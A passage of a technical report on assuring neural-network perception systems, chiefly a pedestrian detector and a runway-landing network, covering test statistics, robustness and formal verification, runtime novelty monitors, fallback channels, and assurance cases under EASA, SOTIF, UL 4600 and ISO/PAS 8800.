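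Suppose an assessor is 90% sure in advance that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100 million encounters. In the worst case, the other 10% of probability lies on miss rates just above the budget of one per million. The odds that the detector meets its budget then start at 9 to 1 and improve slightly with each encounter without a miss. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 755,000 encounters instead of three million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports 69 million miles for the same beliefs scaled to RAND's target, compared with RAND's 275 million.

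The method is much stricter once failures occur. If the detector missed a pedestrian at the end of those 755,000 encounters, the assessor's confidence would fall from 95% to at most 16%. In an example with 43 fatalities, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* found that the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives.

The saving also depends almost entirely on the initial 90% confidence. An assessor who started at 50% would need 2.97 million encounters, about as many as under the rule of three. Starting with 90% confidence in such a low miss rate is hard to justify for a neural network, because engineers cannot identify its weaknesses from the design.

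All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the count. Waymo updated its software during its public road tests, so Zhao and colleagues also used reliability growth models, which allow for improvement over time. They fitted these models to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from the system.

### How far a simulator can stand in for the road

A simulator could run three million encounters in days. The results support a claim about real driving only if the detector behaves the same way in simulation as it does on the road.

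Suppose the developer reconstructs 1,000 real encounters in the simulator, and the detector gives the same result in simulation as on the road every time. By the rule of three, the simulated and real results could still disagree in up to 0.3% of encounters. The real miss rate can exceed the simulated one by as much as the rate of disagreement, so even if the detector missed nothing in simulation, it could still miss up to 3,000 per million in reality. Lowering that limit to one per million would take three million real encounters with matching simulated results, so the simulator would save no driving.

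A developer can avoid this by using simulation for narrower claims. Braking distance follows well-understood physics, and a modest number of track tests can check the simulated values. Glare inside a lens is much harder to simulate accurately. The developer therefore needs separate evidence for each part of the simulator that a claim depends on.

SOTIF and UL 4600 treat test volume and simulation differently. Under SOTIF, the developer justifies the combination of road tests, track tests and simulation used to meet the validation target. The target gives an assessor a number to check. But if it is set in hours, the developer can meet it with easy driving, because an hour on an empty road counts the same as an hour outside a school. For the pedestrian detector, a target set in pedestrian encounters would be better.

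UL 4600 does not prescribe a test distance or a number of scenarios. A developer has to argue in the safety case that the tests are sufficient and that any simulator used to produce the evidence is credible for that purpose. The developer of the driverless taxi can therefore rely on fewer miles and stronger evidence of other kinds, but the assessor has no fixed figure to judge the result against. Neither standard specifies how closely a simulator must match reality.

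### Testing stability and robustness

A network can perform well on average across a test set and still change its output after a tiny change in the image. EASA addresses this in three objectives.

Under LM-11, the applicant analyses how the result of training changes with the random initial weights, the training settings, or errors and substitutions in the training data. For example, the developer might train the pedestrian detector ten times from different starting weights. If all ten networks missed about 1% of pedestrians overall, but between 5% and 60% of those in low sun, the developer would know that the training data did not reliably produce a network that could handle low sun.

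LM-12 requires the applicant to test the trained network's stability under ordinary disturbances, such as camera noise, throughout the ODD, including at its limits. The size of the disturbances should represent conditions in the ODD. For example, the developer could add realistic noise to each test picture and count how many boxes disappear.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, using the same edge, corner, out-of-distribution and adversarial cases as the search for triggers. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they currently seem "limited to local evaluations". Formal methods can also produce new test cases. An optimisation program searches for a small change to an image that makes the network fail, and the developer adds the altered image to the training data.

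### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas a test checks one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. A network is locally robust if it keeps its correct answer for every picture within a small distance of a given one. Exhaustive testing could not establish this because there are too many such pictures. If each of the 8,112 colour values in a 52 × 52 pixel picture may stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has nearly 3,900 digits.

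Most leading tools use bound propagation. They start with the range of values that each pixel can take, then calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If "pedestrian" scores higher than "no pedestrian" throughout the final range, the tool has proved the property.

The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and difference, which each lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds the two results. The true answer is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that treats the sum and difference as unrelated gets a range from −4 to 4. Such errors can grow with every layer until the tool can no longer reach a conclusion. Better methods track how values depend on the inputs, or split the problem into smaller cases, which can take exponentially longer.

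Verification works best when engineers can describe the correct behaviour with a few numbers. Each network for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has five inputs and 300 neurons, and researchers can verify properties over whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. No formula defines all pictures of pedestrians, so proofs about networks that process camera images usually start from individual pictures. If a tool verifies the detector's behaviour on 95% of its test pictures, that percentage is itself a test result and depends on the usual assumptions about independent samples.

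In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters. The largest network, VGG16, classifies whole images, and its tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the entire image. Size alone would therefore not rule out verifying the 30-million-weight pedestrian detector. But the annual competition's object-detection benchmark uses a much-reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector on 52 × 52 pixel images. It tests only whether at least one box still identifies the same object after a small change, so a proof would not show that the detector found every pedestrian.

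Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they produce a variable number of boxes, then discard weak and overlapping ones. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. The paper also describes median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of a picture. This gives guarantees for boxes and classes that hold as long as the total change to the picture stays within a limit.

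Results for other perception tasks are mixed. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies networks that locate several points on an object, such as an aircraft. Its method bounds the points' combined error, which matters more for estimating the aircraft's position than each error separately. The proof covers every blend of an original image and a chosen set of altered copies. If the method finds a possible violation, it returns "unknown", because the calculation may have included outputs the network cannot produce.

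Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) study a more realistic disturbance, camera movement, in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. The team, from Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence, calculated how each pixel changes as the camera shifts or turns in front of a flat surface, then tested a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The method certified only 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. For networks that recognise traffic signs, it certified no images under any movement tested, though many of these runs timed out.

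The method allows for more pixel values than the camera could produce, so the network may not actually fail on an image that the method cannot certify. The runway network had also not been trained for robustness. Even so, an aircraft on approach turns by more than 1 degree, so these proofs would add little to a certification case. The method also assumes a flat scene, which suits runways and traffic signs better than pedestrians.

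In November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, reported gains of 17% to 57.5% in verified accuracy over earlier methods. They limit the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel. Older tools handle this kind of limit poorly because they replace the ball of possible values with a box around it. With 3,072 values, the box's corners are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The five networks in the study classify handwritten digits or pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Chiu and colleagues note that bound propagation can handle millions of neurons but typically becomes less effective as the permitted change grows.

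The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. In the main track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples from three of the seven tools. They also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not another because of rounding. Proofs about the actual code, including its rounding, are much harder to produce. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that general software verifiers solved single-digit percentages of the benchmark problems that contained whole networks.

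### Daedalean's landing system

EASA and Daedalean examined how these methods might fit together in an aircraft. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) ranks their joint reports, published in 2020 and 2021, among the most ambitious public work on certifying machine learning. EASA's concept paper draws on the 2020 report and on flight tests described in a 2022 FAA report.

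Daedalean's system guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways in clear daytime weather. It reduces images from a nose camera to 512 × 512 pixels, and a neural network finds the runway and its four corners in them. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position, combines successive estimates and shows the pilot any deviation from the correct approach path. The pilot flies the aircraft, so the system is at Level 1A.

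Daedalean divided its data by runway and by landing, so that the validation and test sets included runways absent from the training data. Separate groups created the training and test sets, and nobody labelled the test pictures until the test phase. These steps guard against accidental reuse of the test data much better than a rule against looking at the results would. The team then compared performance on familiar and unfamiliar runways, a direct test of whether the network had learned what runways look like or memorised particular ones.

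For LM-04, Daedalean combined a bound based on the network's complexity with an evaluation on test data. It also addressed the dependence between successive images. The requirements limit errors over *sequences* of images, and the conventional filter keeps the probability of error from building up over time.

To check the stability of training, the team retrained the network several times on different parts of the data. There is less evidence on robustness. Daedalean used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the output, and calculated how errors in the network would affect the estimated position. A saliency map can show that a network relies on a nearby building instead of the runway, but not how the network would respond to fog or to a deliberately altered picture. EASA presents its use cases as trials of the guidance and does not expect each one to meet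 every objective.

Before certification, Daedalean would have to repeat much of the verification on the final hardware, because the flight tests used uncertified commercial processors. EASA also finds that the system could contribute to "hazardous" failures. On a large aeroplane, that would normally require level B, which the concept paper does not yet allow for machine learning. The rules for small aircraft are more lenient.

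This kind of assessment would be hard for other researchers to repeat. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), studies of vision-based landing typically use proprietary data or images from a single simulator, and they rarely describe the data set's design or operating domain in detail.

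## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation

The miss rate from testing is a poor guide to how the network will perform on images unlike any in the test set. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when an input or output looks untrustworthy. Another part of the system then has to respond.

### What the regimes expect

EASA has the most detailed objectives. The system must indicate how much confidence to place in the network's output (EXP-04). It must also check that inputs stay within the ODD (EXP-05), that outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06) and that confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). None of these objectives sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, so the applicant has to derive both from the safety assessment.

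The system must record the monitoring results (EXP-08) and enough other data to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). Investigators should be able to use the recording to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and an airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash. For the pedestrian detector, the recording would show whether the monitor had raised an alarm before a near miss.

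EASA also expects that applicants will sometimes be unable to meet all the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. The applicant must then decide whether the remaining risk requires an extra layer of protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provide it (SRM-02). One option is to monitor the network's output, shut the system off when necessary and switch to a traditional backup, which may have to be independent of the network. The extra layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

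SOTIF treats an unfamiliar condition mainly as a reason to change the design. If low sun turns out to be hazardous, the developer can improve the system, restrict the function or have it hand control to the driver. Handover is little help with the pedestrian detector, because the driver is already driving and has about a second to react. A car that drives itself until it asks a human to take over must still perceive the road well enough to drive safely during the handover. With ten seconds' warning at 60 km/h, it travels 167 metres before the driver is in charge.

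UL 4600 assumes that no driver is available. According to UL's scope text, a developer may exclude a condition from the ODD but must argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. For example, if the ODD excludes snow, the developer argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly during a trip. The developer also gives evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the added risk of such stops to be acceptable. A slide presentation by Edge Case Research (2020) also lists ODD violations among the abnormal conditions that a safety case covers.

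A vehicle can also continue with reduced capabilities. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, expects that a system may have several ODDs, each with a list of required behaviours and a list of equipment that must be working. A driverless taxi with a dazzled camera might then continue at a lower speed on fewer roads.

### How the detectors work

Most detectors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The cheapest use the network's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score z, and a function called softmax converts these scores into values that add up to 1:

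pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If a network scores "pedestrian" 2 and "background" 0, softmax gives "pedestrian" a confidence of 0.88. Scores of 10 and 8 give the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. Energy-based detectors instead use the logarithm of Σ e^(zⱼ), where the zⱼ are the scores. This is about 2.1 in the first case and 10.1 in the second. A low value suggests that the image is unlike anything the network has learned. However, networks are often very confident when they are wrong. And if the network misses a pedestrian, there is no box for a monitor to check, unless the monitor also looks at the weak candidate boxes the network normally discards.

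Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The developer runs the training pictures through the network and stores the features from an inner layer. During driving, the monitor calculates how far the features of each new picture lie from the stored ones. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, it is:

D² = Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

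Here μ is a feature's average and σ its standard deviation. A feature value 5 away from μ adds 25 to D² if σ is 1, but only 0.25 if σ is 10. A simpler method draws boxes around clusters of stored features and raises an alarm when a new picture's features fall outside all of them. Like coverage checks based on features, both methods can overlook a pedestrian hidden by glare.

Density models estimate how probable an input is, given the training data. Reconstruction models compress a picture and rebuild it, on the assumption that they will rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly, so a model trained on town streets should rebuild a snowfield badly. Small objects are harder to detect this way because even a badly rebuilt one hardly changes the total error. A distant pedestrian measuring 20 by 50 pixels fills only 0.05% of a 1920 × 1080 picture.

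An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, and the monitor raises an alarm when their outputs disagree. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one. They can also fail in the same way. If sun glare hides a pedestrian in the image, all five will probably miss the pedestrian, and the monitor will then raise no alarm.

A cross-check between sensors can help because it adds information that the camera lacks. The monitor might raise an alarm when the radar detects something in the car's path where the network has drawn no box. This works only if the sensors rarely fail together. Koopman (2021) lists the rate of correlated failures across sensors as one indicator of whether the claims in a UL 4600 safety case still hold.

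A monitor can also compare successive outputs from the same sensor. This check could have flagged the repeated changes in classification before the Tempe crash.

### Measuring a monitor

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as an AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false alarm rate. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

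A car has to use one particular threshold, so developers also need the false alarm rate at that threshold. A common choice is the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. At that setting, a perfect detector has no false alarms, while one that can't tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones also flags about 95% of the familiar inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and reward, found that several detectors had high false alarm rates at this threshold even though their AUROC remained useful for some kinds of anomaly.

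Many papers on image recognition reverse the definition. They set the threshold so that 95% of *familiar* inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A 5% result can therefore be a false alarm rate in one paper and a miss rate in another.

### Results on runway images

Neither measure directly shows how many of the network's errors a monitor prevents. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a small network that finds runways during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The network got 20.2% of the test images wrong, meaning that it missed the runway, drew an extra box or placed its box too inaccurately.

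The team then added three monitors:

- **An ODD monitor** compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path.
- **An image monitor** measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values.
- **A feature monitor** drew boxes around the network's features for correct detections, and rejected outputs outside those boxes.

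The table converts the published results into shares of the wrong and correct images:

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance, although Dario and colleagues take the share of errors caught as evidence that the monitors complement one another. The image monitor alone was hardly better than chance.

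The test somewhat understates the ODD monitor's performance, because the monitor is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach path even if the network handles them correctly. The image monitor was deliberately simple, and more elaborate ones might do better. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Counting alarms for the pedestrian detector

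Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector has a much better monitor, with a false alarm rate of 5% at 95% detection. It checks every other picture, which is ten a second or 36,000 an hour, so it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. The low-sun trigger blinds the network in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which is once in 100,000 hours of driving. The monitor would raise 180 million false alarms for each time this happens.

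The detection rate is also too low. The trigger causes 100 misses per million encounters, and the budget allows only one, so the monitor must catch at least 99% of the triggered encounters even if nothing else causes a miss. A 95% detection rate leaves five misses per million encounters.

The developer can lower the threshold to catch more unfamiliar pictures, but this also causes more false alarms. The next table shows the trade-off, assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow bell curves of equal width and that every picture in a triggered encounter gives the same result.

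| Triggered encounters caught | Misses left per million encounters | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2.2% | 800 |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 1,800 |
| 99% | 1 | 17% | 6,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 42% | 15,000 |

This monitor has an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in a benchmark.

Filtering over time can remove many false alarms. The monitor makes five checks in the half-second before the car must brake, and it could raise an alarm only when at least three are positive. If each check had a 95% detection rate and errors were independent between checks, this would reduce false alarms to about eight an hour and raise the detection rate to 99.9%. Requiring all five checks to be positive would reduce false alarms to about one every 440 hours, but the detection rate would fall to 77%.

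But as with missed pedestrians, the errors are not independent. A street market or a wet tunnel may look unfamiliar for many seconds, and all five checks would then be positive. If all the false alarms came from such scenes, the alarm would still be on 5% of the time, or three minutes of every hour. Similarly, if the monitor classifies the glare in 5% of low-sun encounters as ordinary brightness, it will probably do so in all five checks, and the detection rate will stay at 95%. Filtering also delays the response.

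The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Eight an hour would be far too many if each caused hard braking, but might be acceptable if each only made the car rely more on its radar for a moment.

### Can a monitor learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

One mathematical objection to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is that, in some settings, no method can be guaranteed to become nearly as good as possible with high probability, however many examples it learns from. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved this using the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, for the case in which new data may belong to classes that were absent from training.

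A monitor trained only on familiar images has no examples of what it should reject. If an unfamiliar image can look just like a familiar one, any rule that rejects the unfamiliar image will also reject the familiar one.

Fang also found that some conditions of these theorems may not hold in practice, and identified settings in which OOD detection is learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples that is enough for every case the theory allows, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the number differ from case to case. The weaker definition is less helpful to a developer who does not know which case applies, because they may be unable to tell whether the data set is large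 enough.

The theorems do not rule out a monitor for a named condition, such as low sun. The developer can record low-sun encounters and report how many the monitor catches. But this gives no detection rate for conditions that nobody has thought of, which are the reason to want a general novelty detector.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Another objection is that a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. For instance, the pedestrian detector may still miss people in low sun after training on many low-sun images, and a novelty monitor would raise no alarm.

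Dario and colleagues found the opposite problem when they altered their test images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network still got 71% of the images right, but the image monitor rejected 94% of those correct cases. With the lightest random noise, the monitor caught every error by rejecting almost every image. But with one type of blur at medium strength, it caught only about 15% of the errors.

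One alternative is to look for signs of error instead of novelty, as the feature monitor does. On the ordinary images, it rejected far fewer correct results than the other monitors. The more recent *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, detecting when an object detector has missed a safety-critical object. But a monitor that relies on the network's features can fail along with the network. In the heaviest noise, the network got 82% of the images wrong, and the feature monitor caught only 6% of these errors. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first and using the feature monitor on the rest.

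It can also be reasonable to reject a strange image that the network would have handled correctly, because the developer has no test evidence for such images. This justifies some caution in fog, which is rare for a system designed for clear weather, but not rejecting 39% of the correct results on the ordinary test images.

### A simpler channel that limits the network

No monitor will detect every failure, so engineers can also limit the harm from undetected failures by adding a simpler channel that overrides unsafe outputs from the network. They can check this channel by conventional methods.

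A radar with hand-written code could back up the pedestrian detector by measuring the distance and closing speed of anything in the car's path. The network can request braking, but it cannot cancel a braking request from the radar channel. Because the radar runs all the time, the system does not have to recognise that the sun is low. The radar must still detect 99 of every 100 pedestrians hidden by the sun's glare.

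A backup that starts only after an alarm has to meet a stricter condition:

share of failures that the monitor catches × share of those that the backup handles ≥ 0.99

If the monitor and the backup each succeed 99.5% of the time, together they just meet the target. If the monitor catches only 95% of unfamiliar inputs, they miss the target even if the backup never fails.

A permanently active radar can cause false braking at any time, for example at a steel plate in the road. The developer could reduce this risk by allowing only moderate braking when the radar alone detects an obstacle, but the car would then take longer to stop for a real pedestrian.

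In the driverless taxi, the simpler channel could also limit speed. Suppose it reliably detects pedestrians up to 20 metres away, takes half a second to respond and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The highest speed v from which the taxi can stop in time is given by:

0.5v + v² / (2 × 6) = 20

The answer is 12.8 metres per second, or 46 km/h. At 60 km/h the taxi would need about 31 metres. It has to slow down before a pedestrian appears, so it needs an early warning that the camera is unreliable. A low sun usually lasts for minutes, so the monitor can filter its results over several seconds instead of half a second.

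This approach depends on finding a channel that is simpler but still good enough. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. A radar can detect that something is in the road, but it may not distinguish a child from a rubbish bin. If the radar needs a neural network to make that distinction, the developer has to assure that network too. The two channels must also be independent in practice, since a shared power supply or map error could disable both.

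### When no safe fallback exists

The usual fallback for a driverless vehicle is to stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, which are meant to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". A vehicle on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing has clearly reached one, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), but it is less clear whether a vehicle stopped in a live traffic lane has.

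Stopping can also shift the risk to other people. Koopman and Widen describe reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco. A robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash in a situation it cannot handle may block a fire engine. False alarms make this worse. If 500 taxis each had eight false alarms an hour and stopped every time, they would make 4,000 unnecessary stops an hour.

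An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but a pilot using Daedalean's landing system can ignore the system and land by eye, or climb away and try again. An aircraft with no pilot and little fuel may not be able to try again, so its operator would need to confirm before the approach that another way of landing will remain available.

The pedestrian detector has the same problem on a shorter timescale. If the monitor raises an alarm half a second before the car must brake, the system has no time to start a backup or alert the driver. Unless another sensor already covers the road, the developer must either show that the network meets the whole budget by itself or restrict the function to conditions where it does.

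## Building the assurance case

By this stage the developer of the pedestrian detector has coverage figures, a list of triggers, test results and trials of a monitor. None of these is enough by itself to show that the detector is safe, so the developer uses a safety case, also called an assurance case, to explain how they fit together.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "The detector misses at most one pedestrian per million encounters." Evidence is a record that is relevant to a claim, such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Context specifies what the claim means, for example by defining the ODD. Assumptions are claims that the developer accepts without supporting them in the case.

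Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how several smaller goals support a larger one. Circles at the bottom contain the evidence, called solutions.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recorded missed detection. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For instance, if engineers tuned the network on the test data, the network may still be good, but the test results are no longer sound evidence that it is.

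Some steps in a case are deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The rest depend on judgement. Adelard's method builds a case from five kinds of step, which it calls blocks:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as low sun and all other conditions.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as the same network on a different processor.
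- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "safe" with a limit on misses.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a value from other values.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to evidence.

Each block has a side claim that justifies the step. For the substitution, the side claim would be that the network gives the same bounding boxes on both processors.

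### A case for the pedestrian detector

In words, part of a GSN diagram for the detector and its radar backup might look like this:

- *Goal:* The braking function is acceptably safe from missed pedestrians on town roads.
  - *Context:* speeds up to 60 km/h, and the definition of a hazardous miss.
  - *Assumptions:* one hazardous miss per 10 million hours is acceptable, and the car has 0.1 pedestrian encounters an hour.
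  - *Goal:* By day and on lit streets, the camera and radar together miss at most one pedestrian per million encounters.
    - *Strategy:* separate low sun from all other conditions. **Deductive**, because 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.
    - *Goal:* Low sun causes at most 0.2 misses per million encounters. **Deductive** from the two goals below, because 100 × 1/500 = 0.2.
      - *Goal:* At most 100 in a million encounters have low sun. *Solution:* recordings from cars already on the road. **Judgement** that these resemble future driving.
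      - *Goal:* The camera and radar together miss at most 1 in 500 pedestrians in low sun. *Solution:* 1,500 staged encounters without a miss. **Judgement** that staged encounters resemble real ones.
    - *Goal:* All other conditions cause at most 0.8 misses per million encounters. *Solutions:* the data coverage report, the trigger analysis and a test on 100,000 recorded encounters. **Judgement** that these are enough.
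  - *Goal:* On unlit streets at night, the car recognises that the network is outside its ODD and relies on radar. *Solution:* night trials of the monitor. **Judgement** that the trial streets resemble others.

False braking would need its own branch.

The goal for all other conditions is the weakest part of the case. Even if the camera and radar missed nobody in the 100,000 recorded encounters, the rule of three would support an upper limit of 30 misses per million, nearly 40 times the 0.8 claimed. The coverage report and the trigger analysis would have to make up the difference, but neither measures a miss rate. In a diagram, this goal would have three evidence circles under it and might look better supported than the others.

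The top of the argument also has a gap, because the goal for unlit streets sets no limit on misses, although misses there count towards the same budget. The developer therefore needs a figure for misses by the radar working alone at night, and has to lower the limit for lit streets so that the two together stay within the budget.

### UL 4600's prompts

The developer of the driverless taxi can use UL 4600 to look for such gaps. The standard contains criteria for judging a safety case but leaves the case's layout to the developer. Each clause states a requirement and lists prompts, each graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a panel of 31 experts approved the standard.

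UL specifically requires a few work products, such as a hazard log, but accepts any reasonable way of finding the hazards.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the perception clauses in the voting draft of UL 4600. Sections 8.3 to 8.5 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. To support the claim that perception performs acceptably, the developer must give at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate, and may add other relevant metrics. The taxi's developer could therefore report that the network misses pedestrians in 1% of pictures, an average that hides the low-sun trigger. The developer would still have to argue that this rate is acceptable, and an assessor could object to that argument. The second edition, in 2022, revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking.

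Developers must justify what they exclude from the ODD, and doing so can require further claims. In an example from UL's scope text, a developer who excludes unpaved roads without lane markings argues that the vehicle's maps will keep it off them. The developer must also argue that the vehicle will quickly identify roads that have temporarily lost their markings during repaving.

Another prompt, which is highly recommended, concerns the vehicle's total risk. Suppose the taxi's developer finds 50 hazards and accepts each because it causes at most one collision per 100 million hours. Together they could cause one every 2 million hours. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 bases acceptability on this total. They also note that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk *as defined by the safety case*, so whoever writes the case decides what counts as safe.

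UL admits that its requirements are possibly not sufficient, partly because its lists of prompts are not exhaustive. It expects design teams to add to them. A team could answer every prompt and still fail to consider a pedestrian whose coat matches a hedge. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division and a member of the panel, told Mobility Engineering Tech, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

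### SOTIF's release decision

SOTIF leads up to a release decision under clause 12, where the developer reviews the evidence from the earlier work and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the process to a simulated braking system. They describe it as a loop in which the developer modifies the function and repeats the analysis if the risk from known or unknown scenarios is still too high after testing.

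Borg and colleagues note that SOTIF leaves each organisation to decide how to collect evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. For the pedestrian detector, reviewers under clause 12 would face the same gap between 30 and 0.8 misses per million. They could reject the release or restrict the function, but SOTIF has no rule for how far they may rely on judgement to close such a gap.

### The ISO/PAS 8800 argument in BSI's example

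ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument about the AI system itself. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). The example concerns a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car on British roads.

Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. He uses this number and the car's braking performance to derive requirements for the network, such as detecting a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and the error in a sign's position.

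The next step turns these into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a requirement that engineers can test during training. This metric combines misses, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The network must reach the threshold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins then derives five data requirements, such as an equal number of samples of each sign type. The argument has five fragments, each added as its evidence becomes available.

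The example makes it easy to trace a data requirement back to a hazard, but several of the steps depend on judgement:

- **Frames and signs.** A network could miss every frame of 1 sign in 20 and still detect signs in 95% of frames. The system's designers must therefore show that the 95% figure really meets the limit on missed signs.
- **The combined metric.** Networks with different mixtures of misses and false detections can all score 0.90. Hawkins accordingly says that the developer must justify the threshold against all three original requirements.
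- **Completeness.** The data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions. The list gives 1,728 combinations before engineers remove impossible ones. Multiplied by the data set's 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304, but the set has only about 52,000 images.
- **Balance.** Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the example merges them into a single class. The data then meet the requirement for equal numbers, but the network can no longer tell those signs apart.

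Hawkins wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test uses artificial haze, and the chosen network keeps its precision above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This supports a claim about the network's precision up to that level, but a comparison with people would need results from human drivers. Hawkins suggests that the developer might respond to such a finding by renegotiating the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

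### EASA's objectives as a substitute for an argument

EASA asks applicants to meet numbered objectives, such as DM-07 on data verification and LM-14 on the generalisation bound, rather than make one overall argument about the network. Its choice of objectives replaces an argument that they are sufficient together. A common set of objectives prevents applicants from quietly leaving out a difficult topic and lets assessors compare projects. But applicants do not have to document why the objectives are sufficient for their particular product. An applicant could meet every objective without ever adding up the network's missed detections across day and night.

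DO-178C works in a similar way for conventional software, where engineers can draw on decades of experience to choose activities that prevent errors. They have much less experience with neural networks. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises a 2024 seminar where experts concluded that the field needs a validated theory of what to control in machine learning development, and why. The experts recommended gaining experience in low-criticality applications first. EASA's refusal to accept machine learning at the highest assurance levels is consistent with that advice.

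### AMLAS and a complete published case

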